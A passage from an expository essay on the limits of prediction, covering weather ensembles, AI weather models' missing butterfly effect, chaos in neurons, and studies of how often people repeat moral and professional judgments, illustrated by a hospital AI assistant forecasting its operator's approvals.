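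Averaging helps because it reduces fast changes and leaves slow ones. Suppose each day's departure from the normal temperature is the sum of a slow part with a variance of 1, which forecasters can predict from the state of the ocean, and a daily part with a variance of 16, which they can't. On a single day, the predictable share of the variance is 1/(1 + 16), or about 6%. If the daily parts are independent, averaging over 30 days divides their variance by 30 and leaves the slow part unchanged, so the predictable share rises to 1/(1 + 16/30), or about 65%. The real gain is smaller because hot days tend to follow hot days, so the daily parts cancel less.

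Averaging doesn't help if the slow part is missing or nobody can predict it. For example, ECMWF's seasonal forecasts of rainfall four to six months ahead are somewhat overconfident in the tropics and not reliable at all in Europe, where ECMWF recommends against using them except in unusual circumstances.

Climate change is predictable because projections of warming depend mainly on how much greenhouse gas people add to the air, and hardly at all on the exact state of the atmosphere today. Quanta Magazine's *The Climate Change Paradox* (2025) describes the climate as chaotic and volatile, but climate change as simple and predictable.

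Similarly, an AI might be able to forecast quite accurately what share of this year's requests the operator at the research hospital will approve, but not her verdict on one data set next Tuesday. Coarse forecasts like this help with only some decisions. A forecast of the season's average rainfall can help a farmer choose which crop to plant, but it can't help a couple choose a Saturday for an outdoor wedding. An assistant deciding whether to release one particular data set is in the couple's position, unless its operator's slowly changing views settle the case.

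### A forecast that uses the answer

In the past few years, weather forecasting has been changed by AI models, neural networks that learn from about 40 years of reconstructed past weather. A network takes the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state some hours later, and forecasters feed that prediction back in to go further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that these models beat the best physics-based ones on many common measures of skill, using a small fraction of the computing power. This was a surprise because, by one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records.

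ECMWF now also runs an AI ensemble. According to its *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, every member uses the same network, and members differ only in their starting states and the random noise that enters the model.

Researchers have also used the AI models to re-examine the two-week limit. Vonich and Hakim asked how long a forecast could stay accurate if it began from the best possible starting state. They ran an AI model called GraphCast from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with the actual weather over the next 14 days. They then adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, reran the forecast, and repeated this many times. These adjustments reduced the errors ten days ahead by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case.

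For 61 of the starting times, they fitted 32 days of weather instead. The resulting forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern had statistically significant skill out to 33 days, and skill that meteorologists usually consider useful out to 27.5 days. The changes to the starting states were no larger than the typical errors in estimates of those states.

Nobody can use this method to forecast next month, because it requires knowing next month's weather. But Vonich and Hakim argue that if such starting states exist, large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least a month, and errors in small eddies and clouds may have only a weak effect on it.

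However, a change to the starting state can improve a forecast without making the starting state more accurate. If GraphCast moves storms east too slowly, starting them too far east will improve its forecast. To test for this, Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted starting states to a second AI model, Pangu-Weather. Four days ahead, its errors fell by 21% on average, about a third of the 62% reduction in GraphCast, and some of its forecasts got worse. That fraction may understate how much of the improvement came from more accurate starting states, because Pangu-Weather can't take in all of the information that GraphCast uses. Still, much of the improvement seems to have come from offsetting GraphCast's own errors.

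Small changes to a starting state can greatly change a forecast weeks later, so someone who already knows the outcome can adjust the start to bring the model closer to it. When Vonich and Hakim averaged all their adjustments and added the result to every starting state, the errors fell by only 1–2%, so nearly all of the benefit came from tailoring each start to a known outcome. They could not have matched an arbitrary sequence of weather this way, however, because the starting state contains only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather it has to reproduce. They have shown that GraphCast can follow the real atmosphere for a month from the right starting state, but not that anyone could find that state in time to make a forecast.

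### The missing butterfly effect

AI weather models don't seem to have the right sensitivity to small errors, which is another reason to be careful about using GraphCast to study the limits of prediction. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested six of these models. They started small ensembles from states that differed by a thousand times less than the usual uncertainty, and did the same with ICON, a physics-based model. In the most detailed version of ICON, the variance in wind between ensemble members grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. This fits Lorenz's account, in which errors grow fastest at the smallest scales.

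None of the AI models reproduced this behavior in a physically consistent way. In some, including Pangu-Weather, small differences grew no faster than large ones. If these models were right, forecasters could predict as far ahead as they liked by making their measurements precise enough. Others, including GraphCast, did show fast growth at first, but it came from numerical noise and was unrelated to rain. In two models, the fast growth disappeared when Selz and Craig switched from graphics chips, which the models normally use, to ordinary processors.

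Selz and Craig also varied the size of the starting error. In the ICON weather model, reducing this error to a tenth of its present size extended the forecast range at a steady rate. Further reductions helped less and less, and the range leveled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on how much forecast error one accepts, and all the runs began on the same day in June 2021. The real atmosphere's limit may also differ from the model's.

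The AI models' lack of a butterfly effect doesn't appear to harm everyday forecasts. Current forecasts start with errors so large that the growth of much smaller ones hardly matters, and all the AI models handled the growth of large errors about as well as ICON.

Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, conclude that even AI models trained to produce a realistic range of outcomes struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of uncertainty at small scales. They ran 50-member ensembles of four such models, starting from the same day in June 2021. In all four, the uncertainty moved from smaller to larger scales over time, as it should. The clearest evidence of the problem comes from NeuralGCM-ENS, whose spread at a scale of about 400 km began more than ten times smaller than the spread in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and did not catch up.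 The other three models began with about as much spread as they could have at that scale, so the experiment could not show whether a smaller spread would have grown quickly.

### Why leaving out detail can help

Selz and Craig suspected that AI weather models fail to reproduce the butterfly effect because they are trained on reconstructions of past weather, which contain errors much larger than the tiny differences in the test. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found the same failure in AI models they had trained on simulated weather, which has no such errors. They attribute it to coarse-graining, which means describing a system by its large or slow features and leaving out fine detail. The training data for AI weather models don't show individual small clouds, and the snapshots are often 6 to 24 hours apart.

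To test this explanation, they used Lorenz 96, a simplified set of equations in which 8 slow variables represent large weather patterns and 256 fast variables represent small-scale processes. They trained networks of identical design on different parts of the data. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but had no butterfly effect. Their Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small errors grow, was about an eighth of the true value. Networks trained on all the variables at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

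Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. It consists of four networks, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were skillful for 9.3 days, and tiny differences grew slowly. With 1-hour steps, tiny differences grew much faster, somewhat as they do in ICON, but the forecasts were skillful for only 2.0 days.

The 1-hour network might forecast poorly in this comparison simply because it has to run 24 times to cover a day, and each run can add an error. But in the Lorenz 96 experiments, networks given only the slow variables mostly kept their good forecasts and slow error growth even at the shortest time step, so leaving out the fast variables had a separate effect, at least in that system. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not call the 1-hour network's behavior the real butterfly effect, because the network produces small-scale variation that is barely present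 in the data.

Another sign that AI models learn a smoother system than the real one comes from networks trained to run the weather backward. One of these could recover the large-scale pattern 6.5 days into the past, while the matching forward model could predict it 9.1 days ahead. Recovering the past this way should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing erase small differences as time goes forward, so small errors grow extremely fast when a physics-based model runs backward. A network can avoid this growth only if it has not learned the small, fast motions where it would begin.

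Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the networks learn the average effect of clouds on a storm without simulating the clouds. When a physics-based model simulates clouds in detail, errors in the simulated clouds grow quickly and affect the rest of the forecast. Skipping that simulation is therefore an advantage when predicting where the storm will be in five days.

But it also means that a model can forecast a system well and still be badly wrong about how sensitive the system is. Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave open the question of what this means for probability forecasts several weeks ahead, which need the members of an ensemble to diverge at the right rate.

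The hospital's AI assistant could make the same kind of mistake. It might predict most of the operator's verdicts correctly from her general habits. Suppose it then simulates her 50 times to test how settled her view of the data set is, with small changes such as a bad night's sleep or a different lunch companion, and gets a yes every time. Perhaps she would say yes whatever happened, or perhaps the assistant's model of her leaves out the things that could change her mind. More simulations with the same model would not show which is true, but evidence about how much real people's answers vary might.

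## Is a person making a judgment a chaotic system?

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson reviewed the evidence for chaos in the brain in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) and concluded that nobody, however intelligent, could completely predict what a human brain will do. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every brain contains tiny uncertainties that no measurement can remove.
2. The activity of neurons makes these uncertainties grow, often within a second.
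3. The growth continues from one scale to the next until it affects what the person does.
4. Some human behavior is therefore unpredictable to any intelligence.

AI Impacts calls the claim that all behavior is unpredictable clearly false, and gives some reasons why people are often easy to predict. The relevant parts of the brain may not be behaving chaotically at the time, or they may be chaotic but have steady statistics. So even if the argument about chaos is right about brains, it may not apply to an overseer's verdicts.

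### Uncertainty that no one can remove

The first step is hard to dispute. AI Impacts supports it with a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in which a tiny demon guards a gate between two containers of gas. The demon watches the molecules and lets only the fast ones through in one direction. This heats one container and cools the other without any work, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. If a superintelligence has to obey that law, it can't track the motion of individual molecules, in a gas or in a brain.

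Neurons are sensitive to events on this scale. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, and that voltage depends on membrane channels that seem to open and close partly at random. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (Aaronson, 2013) quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knew how much of this randomness comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary heat. A forecaster can't measure either source precisely enough to remove the randomness.

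### Do small differences grow?

Some of the best evidence for chaos in nerve cells comes from a squid nerve fiber about half a millimeter thick. The standard equations for this fiber have four variables and can produce steady, regular or chaotic activity. Experimenters have seen similar behavior in real fibers, though AI Impacts notes that some used electrical or chemical conditions far from those in a living squid.

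A recent test supports the older finding. In *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, Choi, Chanu and Park (2026) trained a neural network to predict the next change in a series of measurements. The network can learn to predict a chaotic series a short way ahead because the series follows a rule, but it should fail on pure noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, known chaotic systems scored close to 1 and known noise scored below about 0.1. The network's predictions for a squid fiber closely matched the recording.

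Neurons in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, seem more dependable on their own. According to *The Case of the Noisy Neurons* (2004), a cortical neuron responds the same way every time an experimenter stimulates it directly with an electrode. It behaves erratically in a living animal because of the signals it receives from other neurons, so any chaos in the cortex is probably a property of the network.

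*Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) estimates that one extra spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron produces when it fires, leads to about 28 additional spikes in the neurons that receive it in the cortex of a living rat. If each of those had the same effect, there would be about 784 more at the next step and 22,000 at the one after. Inhibitory neurons, which make other neurons less likely to fire, must cancel most of this growth, or every stray spike would set off a seizure. But they don't have to restore the original pattern of spikes, because the cortex can keep firing at the same overall rate while different neurons fire at different times.

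Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons of awake mice and recorded 100 to 300 neighboring neurons. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the neighbors were firing more. The measured effect then faded quickly, but this doesn't rule out lasting growth in the effect of the extra spikes, because the researchers averaged the results of stimulating each neuron 100 times or more. If the network is chaotic, the extra spikes could change later activity in a different way on every trial, and those changes would cancel out in the average.

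A direct test would require running the same brain twice from the same state, once with the extra spike and once without it. Theorists can do this with simulated networks. In many of these, each neuron receives strong excitation and strong inhibition that nearly cancel, so it fires irregularly, whenever excitation happens to exceed inhibition. The results depend on the model neuron, as Monteforte and Wolf (2010) describe in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State*. An influential early analysis used neurons that are either on or off, and found that small differences grew faster than exponentially, with an infinite Lyapunov exponent. Monteforte and Wolf used a more detailed neuron and found ordinary chaos. *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) used another common type of neuron and found that small disturbances died out, even though the neurons still fired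 very irregularly.

Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, traced much of the difference to how abruptly a neuron fires once it reaches its threshold. If it fires gradually, small differences in the network's state grow almost all the time. If it fires abruptly, the network is nearly stable for long periods, interrupted by short bursts in which those differences grow very fast. They think the real cortex is like the abrupt case. They also found that firing rates and irregularity hardly changed as the network went from strongly chaotic to stable. Irregular firing is therefore poor evidence of chaos, and anything in the brain that depends only on firing rates might be the same with or without chaos.

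Heninger and Johnson's figure of less than one second is the time an error takes to double, and a forecast can stay useful through many doublings if its initial error is small enough. They cite doubling times of 5 to 10 milliseconds for a group of neurons in guinea pigs, and 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for the human brain during an epileptic seizure. An error that starts at a billionth of the tolerable size needs about 30 doublings to become intolerable, which takes up to 0.3 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 9 to 15 seconds at the seizure rate. Even a forecast that lasts 15 seconds is of little use to an assistant trying to predict what its operator will think next week.

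### Chaos or noise in the whole brain?

An electroencephalogram, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, each of which picks up signals from millions of neurons. A chaotic EEG in a healthy, waking person would suggest that small differences grow large enough to affect the whole brain. AI Impacts found that researchers disagree about whether such EEGs are chaotic. Some report signs of chaos, and others show that certain kinds of noise produce the same signs.

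The dispute has lasted for decades partly because the usual methods are unreliable. Choi and colleagues point out that noise, like chaos, can give a positive Lyapunov exponent. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) still estimates Lyapunov exponents from short stretches of EEG as a measure of "chaoticity", while *Capturing Aperiodic Temporal Dynamics of EEG Signals through Stochastic Fluctuation Modeling* (2025) models the signal as random fluctuation. *Criticality supports cross-frequency cortical-thalamic information transfer during conscious states* cautions that researchers can be fairly sure how chaotic a brain is only in simulations.

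Sources disagree about whether even epileptic seizures are chaotic. AI Impacts calls the EEG during a seizure clearly chaotic, but a 2026 review, *Advances in local field potential research in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, describes seizures as periodic, which is the opposite of chaotic, and puts the normal waking brain near the boundary between order and chaos.

Whether the brain is chaotic or noisy may not matter much to someone trying to predict a verdict, because either kind of brain would be hard to predict in detail. The operator's verdict on the data set may still be predictable even if the voltages on her scalp are unpredictable.

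### How small differences can disappear

Heninger and Johnson compare the brain with a computer. The atoms in a computer chip move unpredictably, but engineers design the chip so that each bit stays at 0 or 1 whatever the atoms do. As a result, a program that starts twice from the same state gives the same answer. They argue that the brain has no such protection, because neurons have complicated dynamics of their own. Their argument is weakest on whether an unbroken chain of chaos runs from atoms to behavior. They say this is hard to show, and claim only that such a chain probably exists in some important part of the brain in some circumstances.

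There is some evidence that small changes in the brain can affect behavior. *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations* cites experiments in which rodents could detect the stimulation of a single neuron in the cortex. But the experimenters made that neuron fire a rapid series of spikes, a much larger disturbance than the movement of a few molecules. Noticing a signal is also a simpler task than judging whether to release medical data.

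Averaging can remove small differences. London and colleagues concluded that the voltage of a neuron in the cortex is so noisy that the brain probably relies on a rate code, in which the number of spikes, rather than their exact timing, carries the information. Suppose a decision depends on the average firing rate of 10,000 neurons, each of which fires about five times a second with a variance of 5. If they vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is √(5/10,000), or about 0.022 spikes per second, which is less than half a percent of the average rate. The 28 additional spikes in London's estimate would change the average by only 0.0028, about an eighth of the standard deviation.

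Averaging works less well when neurons vary together. If each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over *N* neurons is

(σ²/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ),

where σ² is the variance of one neuron. Ribeiro and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.05 between the neurons they had chosen and their neighbors before stimulation. With ρ = 0.05, the standard deviation in the example rises to 0.5 spikes per second, or 10% of the average rate, and adding more neurons hardly reduces it. Averaging removes the noise that is private to each neuron, but not the ups and downs that many neurons share.

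Some of these shared changes have causes that an observer could find. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded neurons in mice feeling objects with their whiskers. Once they accounted for exactly when a whisker touched something, the responses varied much less than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. An observer who hadn't tracked the whiskers might have mistaken much of the variation for noise.

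Small differences also disappear when a system settles into a stable state. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom, so its final position doesn't depend on where it started. *The Dynamical Regime of Sensory Cortex* (Hennequin, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2018) explains the variability of neurons in sensory areas similarly, as fluctuations around one stable state that depends on what the animal is sensing. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is On the Brink of Chaos* (2014) reports that neurons in many species fire less variably once a stimulus appears. In the simulations in *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012), neurons with a changing input sometimes fired at precisely repeatable moments, even though the network as a whole was strongly chaotic.

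A yes-or-no choice requires at least two stable states, one for each answer, like two valleys with a ridge between them. A small push makes no difference to where a marble ends up if it starts well down one side, but if it starts on top of the ridge, a small push determines which valley it rolls into.

### Easy questions and close ones

Psychologists often describe quick choices with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up, with some noise, until it reaches a bound. Let *x* be how far the operator leans toward yes. It starts at 0 and changes according to

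d*x* = μ d*t* + σ d*W*.

The drift μ is the steady push from her reasons, positive if they favor yes and negative if they favor no. The term σ d*W* is random noise of strength σ. She says yes if *x* reaches *a* and no if it reaches −*a*. The chance that she says yes is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μ*a*/σ²)).

This is the same curve that developers use to train reward models, with 2μ*a*/σ² in place of the difference between two scores. In the table, *a* and σ are 1, and the unit of time is set so that a perfectly balanced question takes 10 seconds on average. The fourth column assumes that the noise is independent on the two occasions and she doesn't remember her first answer.

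| Question | Drift μ | Chance of yes | Chance that two answers match | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly balanced | 0 | 50% | 50% | 10 s |
| Close | 0.42 | 70% | 58% | 9.5 s |
| Fairly clear | 1 | 88% | 79% | 7.6 s |
| Easy | 3 | 99.75% | 99.5% | 3.3 s |
| Very easy | 5 | 99.995% | 99.99% | 2 s |

The noise is equally strong in every row. If someone asks the operator whether to publish her patients' names, her reasons all favor the same answer, and she gives it almost every time, however chaotic her neurons are. If the question is balanced, the noise determines her answer. A small influence, such as a slightly friendlier email, also has more effect on balanced questions. If it adds 0.1 to the drift, it raises the chance of yes from 50% to 55% on the balanced question, but only from 99.75% to 99.80% on the easy one.

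The operator can make her answers more consistent by demanding more evidence before she decides. Doubling *a* on the close question raises the chance of yes from 70% to 84%, though she takes about 33 seconds to answer. On a perfectly balanced question, doubling *a* leaves the chance at 50%.

The model is less useful for a verdict that takes a week. It assumes the drift stays constant while the operator thinks, but over a week she may think of a new argument or hear one from a colleague, and the drift may change or even reverse. Which arguments she comes across could depend on small accidents unrelated to noise in her neurons.

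Under this model, though, Heninger and Johnson's argument seems to apply to a verdict given now mainly when the question is close. Unpredictable noise may then settle the answer, in which case no intelligence can know it in advance. The same noise has almost no effect on a one-sided question. Neural evidence can't show how many of an overseer's questions are close, but researchers can get some idea by asking people the same question twice.

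The distinction also matters for proposals that rely on a computer model of a person's brain, as Christiano's did. AI Impacts argues that even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching the original within about a second. If the copy has the same reasons and the same amount of noise, it should still agree with the original on easy questions. On a close question, its answer would be like one forecast in a weather ensemble, so a single run couldn't show how likely a yes was.

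### Can anyone know the odds?

In the drift-diffusion model, even a balanced question has definite odds. Aaronson asks whether human choices always have definite odds. In his example, almost everyone would give a one-half chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones stock average will be even three weeks from now, but reasonable people could argue forever about the probability that humans will contact an extraterrestrial civilization within 500 years. Economists call the second kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight, who wrote about it in the 1920s. Someone facing it might give a range, such as a 10% to 30% chance that a homeowner will default on a mortgage, and refuse to be more exact.

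Randomness alone doesn't make a person unpredictable in Aaronson's sense. Physicists know the exact odds of radioactive decay, so he counts a radioactive atom as a mechanism. He asks whether even the odds of human choices could be unknown.

Aaronson suggests one way this could happen. In quantum mechanics, no procedure can copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one generally disturbs it. Some quantum states, which he calls freebits, might have survived from the early universe without ever passing through anything that a forecaster could have measured to learn their odds. If a freebit reached someone's brain and chaos there amplified its effects until a neuron fired, nobody could have given a probability for the choice that followed. Aaronson is himself skeptical of this picture. He claims only that it is consistent with known physics and that evidence could count against it, since it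 requires a freebit to affect the brain within a reasonable time, such as ten seconds rather than a year, and to leave no other traces that a forecaster could read.

Some people reject Knightian uncertainty altogether, arguing that anyone's probability for an event can be inferred from the bets they accept. Aaronson answers that this assumes a rational person must be willing to take one side of every bet. He adds that two rational people can start from different assumptions and reach different probabilities, in which case we can learn something about the bettors from their bets, but not any objective odds.

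Another objection is that people are easy to predict, as advertisers know. Aaronson agrees that they often are, but he imagines a machine that correctly predicts what people will eat for dinner, which films they will watch and which socks they will wear, yet is regularly wrong about the decisions that change their lives. An assistant with that record would be useful for routine requests, but it would be dangerous to rely on its predictions for the few requests that matter most.

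Aaronson also explains why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to the weather. He imagines a supercomputer that gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. Adding one butterfly might change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, because the computer has already averaged over the effects of millions of other butterflies. He thinks brains may be different, because one extra signal can push a critical neuron over its threshold, and because a single bad decision can affect the rest of someone's life.

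His first reason seems weak. A brain also contains an enormous number of other small disturbances, and a forecaster who averages over butterflies can average over those too. One freebit would noticeably change the odds only if its effect were large compared with all the other noise. His second reason is correct, since nobody can make the hospital's data set private again once it is public. That makes a wrong forecast more harmful, but it doesn't show that the odds are unknowable.

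The objection Aaronson takes most seriously imagines a computer program that converses as well as a person and, when it can't choose between two options, breaks the tie using the movements of a gerbil in a box across the room. If nobody can assign odds to the gerbil's movements, nobody can assign odds to some of the program's choices. But the gerbil contributes nothing to the program's intelligence, and it seems absurd that removing it would take away the program's freedom. Aaronson replies that a brain may have no comparable part to remove, because its noise and its thinking may be impossible to separate. He thinks whether they can be separated is still an open question for neuroscience.

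A forecaster might care less about whether the program is free than about how often it relies on the gerbil. If it does so only to break ties, its other choices remain predictable. Nobody has found a freebit, and an assistant can lack trustworthy odds for more ordinary reasons. For example, its operator may face a kind of request she has never seen before, or the distribution of her possible verdicts may be changing unpredictably.

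### Does the brain need chaos?

Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos is useful, since evolution would otherwise have removed more of it. Their best example is the part of a rabbit's brain that processes smells. Its activity is normally chaotic, but when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned, the activity becomes regular, with a different rhythm for each smell. This might let the brain store many memories and retrieve them quickly. According to Nautilus, however, Walter Freeman, who led much of this early research, drew extreme conclusions from limited data.

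Critics reply that a random number generator could do any useful job that chaos does in a brain. They argue that because people can reliably do very unlikely things, such as traveling to the moon, their brains must pick up regularities in the world. Sensitivity to tiny disturbances can't explain this success, because its effects are unpredictable. It can supply variety, as when a moth flies erratically to escape a bat, but the critics seem right that random numbers would serve the moth just as well. If the rabbit findings hold up, they are a harder case, because there the brain would be using the structure of the chaos and not just its unpredictability. Even then, the findings wouldn't show that a machine couldn't do the same job, because a computer can simulate a chaotic system.

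The same critics accept that chaos would prevent anyone from forecasting a particular person's exact thoughts hours or days ahead, but say it would be crazy to expect such a forecast. None of the proposals for following an overseer's judgment requires one. The hospital's assistant only needs to know whether its operator will approve the release, and she could reach the same verdict through many different trains of thought.

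## How often do people answer the same question differently?

The simplest way to measure how much a person's answers vary is to ask her the same question twice. In psychology, test-retest agreement is the share of her answers that match on the two occasions. Response instability is how often she answers differently when nothing relevant has changed. Researchers have measured both rates for moral choices and professional judgments, and the operator's decision about the data set has elements of each.

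### Who should get the kidney?

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants made 60 of these choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices appeared in every session. In the larger of the paper's two studies, with 52 participants, each of the six appeared twice per session, and the researchers shuffled the layout to make the repeats harder to recognize.

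Three of the six were easy, and almost everyone chose the same patient. Participants disagreed on the other three. In one of these, patient A would gain 25 years of life from the transplant and patient B would gain 20, but B had waited two years longer and would be able to work more afterwards. About 63% of the answers favored A.

For each case, the researchers calculated how often each participant gave their usual answer, meaning the patient they chose more often. The average was at least 99% on the easy cases. On the hard ones it was 86–88%, so people departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Across both studies, Boerstler and colleagues put this rate at around 10–18% for controversial cases. On the hard cases, some participants always gave the same answer and others split theirs evenly. Only 5 of the 52 were perfectly consistent on all six cases.

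Carelessness seems unlikely to explain the differing answers, even though the participants had nothing at stake. Careless people would change their answers on easy cases too, and the participants hardly ever did. They also spent longer on their unusual answers than on their usual ones (13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one hard case), which we wouldn't expect if they were clicking at random.

Close calls seem to explain the inconsistency better. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave to features such as years of life gained, then used those weights to score every patient. On the hard cases, people were less consistent when the two patients' scores were closer, as the drift-diffusion model predicts. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much, since the patients in one of the easy cases differed on as many features as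 those in the hard cases.

The model doesn't explain as well why the unusual answers were slower. In its simplest version, yes and no answers to a given question take equally long on average. Perhaps how strongly a person's reasons favor one answer varies from day to day, and her unusual answers tend to come on days when the question seems more evenly balanced to her than usual. Or perhaps the less consistent participants were slower.

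### Changed answers and changed minds

A person may answer the same question differently because of a passing mood or because she has come to weigh things differently. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) looked for both in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a study of 404 people who chose which patient should get a kidney in three to five sessions about two days apart. On average, participants departed from their usual answers 6–20% of the time, and more often on cases with more tradeoffs.

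These percentages probably understate how inconsistent people are. Both kidney studies count whichever answer a person gave more often as her usual one, so nobody can score below 50%, and chance raises the scores of inconsistent people. Someone who flipped a coin for each of six repeats (two in each of three sessions) would score about 66% on average.

To look for lasting change, Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical rule to each person's 60 answers from each session. They checked how often the rules from two sessions would choose the same patient in 10,000 new cases. Agreement tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation with elapsed time was weak (−0.12).

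In a similar comparison, Boerstler and colleagues had found that rules fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed on about 80% of cases, while rules fitted to different people's answers agreed on about 73%. A rule fitted to only 60 answers is imprecise, so this small gap may understate how much more people agree with themselves than with strangers. When the researchers simulated participants who followed one fixed policy without error, the fitted rules still agreed on only about 89% of cases. Real people's inconsistent answers would make their fitted rules vary even more, whether or not their priorities had changed. The decline with time in the later study is therefore better evidence of drift than the gap between 80% and 89%.

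About half of the people in that study answered the repeated cases fairly consistently, and they tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these people may have been getting tired or working out what mattered to them. Another 153 people answered inconsistently and changed the rules they used, and they were harder to predict. Neural networks each trained on one person's answers had error rates 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the most consistent one, and their errors on this group generally increased as more choices passed since training. For a language model trained on everyone's answers together, the difference between the two groups was 5 points.

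If people change their answers because they have thought about the question, an AI that follows their judgment should probably accept the change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether reflection explains such changes. They used six dilemmas in which someone could save five people by causing the death of one. For example, a surgeon could kill a patient and use his organs to save five others, or a visitor to a chemical plant could divert poison gas into a room with fewer workers. The 288 participants rated each action twice, about a week apart, on a scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". On average, 14% of them reversed their answer to a given dilemma, moving from one side of the scale to the other. The surgeon dilemma had the fewest reversals (8%) and the gas dilemma had the most (20%). A week later, 241 of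 the participants rated the dilemmas a third time, and 12% reversed.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that participants who had reversed a judgment between the first two sessions had odds of reversing it again by the third that were about five times higher than other participants' odds of a reversal. They concluded that the changes did not generally persist. If participants had changed their minds for a reason, they should mostly have stuck with the new view.

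That conclusion may be a little strong. If the overall rate is 12% and earlier reversers have five times the odds, then roughly a third of the earlier reversals were followed by another. If the answers were pure noise, the share would be half. A person whose answers are independent draws with fixed odds is as likely to say yes and then no as no and then yes, so after a change her third answer differs from her second half the time on average. If the changes were all lasting, the share would be near zero. A third falls between the two, which suggests that some of the changes were real changes of view. The estimate is rough because the odds come from a statistical model that also adjusts for differences between participants.

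Few of the reversals seem to have come from reflection. Almost half of the participants said they had thought about the dilemmas between sessions or discussed them with someone, but those who said they had changed their minds as a result accounted for only about 19% of the reversals. The true share could be higher because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge, participants may not have known why they changed. Scores on tests of open-mindedness and reflectiveness were also weak predictors of who would reverse.

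*On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that people's answers to such contrived dilemmas were about as stable as their answers to two standard questionnaires about moral values.

### Professionals who judge the same case twice

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, uses the term "occasion noise" for variation in one person's judgments of the same case caused by irrelevant circumstances, such as mood or fatigue. The book focuses mainly on professionals, whose training might be expected to protect them from it.

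Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints each that they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them the pairs were repeats. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and about 90% of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers.

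As with the kidney choices, examiners were most inconsistent in hard cases. They repeated 92% of the matches they had rated easy or moderate, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive". When examiners contradicted themselves on a print, they nearly always disagreed with each other about it too.

Fingerprint comparisons have right answers, so this study could also measure how often examiners repeated their mistakes. Examiners who had wrongly ruled out a true match made the same mistake only 30% of the time on the retest. A single verdict from an overseer might likewise be a mistake she would not repeat, but for most moral questions nobody can look up the right answer to check.

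Doctors also sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. Bänfer, Diezko and colleagues (2026), in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, had pathologists score the same 15 tumor samples on both days of a training course. The score is the percentage of tumor cells that carry a certain protein, and it helps determine which drugs a patient gets. The pathologists agreed with themselves 96% of the time on whether the score reached 1%, and 91% of the time on whether it reached 50%. In *Inter- and intraobserver variation between radiologists*, four radiologists read 65 lung scans twice, and each disagreed with their own first reading on 11 to 21 of them.

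How often people repeat their answers can depend more on the type of case than on their profession. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), pathologists from eight US states interpreted 60 breast specimens twice, at least nine months apart. A later paper, *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, gives figures that appear to come from that study. Pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous.

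None of these figures is the error rate of a profession, because Ulery and colleagues chose challenging prints and the organizers of the pathology course chose many samples near the cutoffs. An operator who gets mostly routine requests would be more consistent overall, and one who sees only the requests that nobody else could settle would be less consistent.

### The ceiling on prediction

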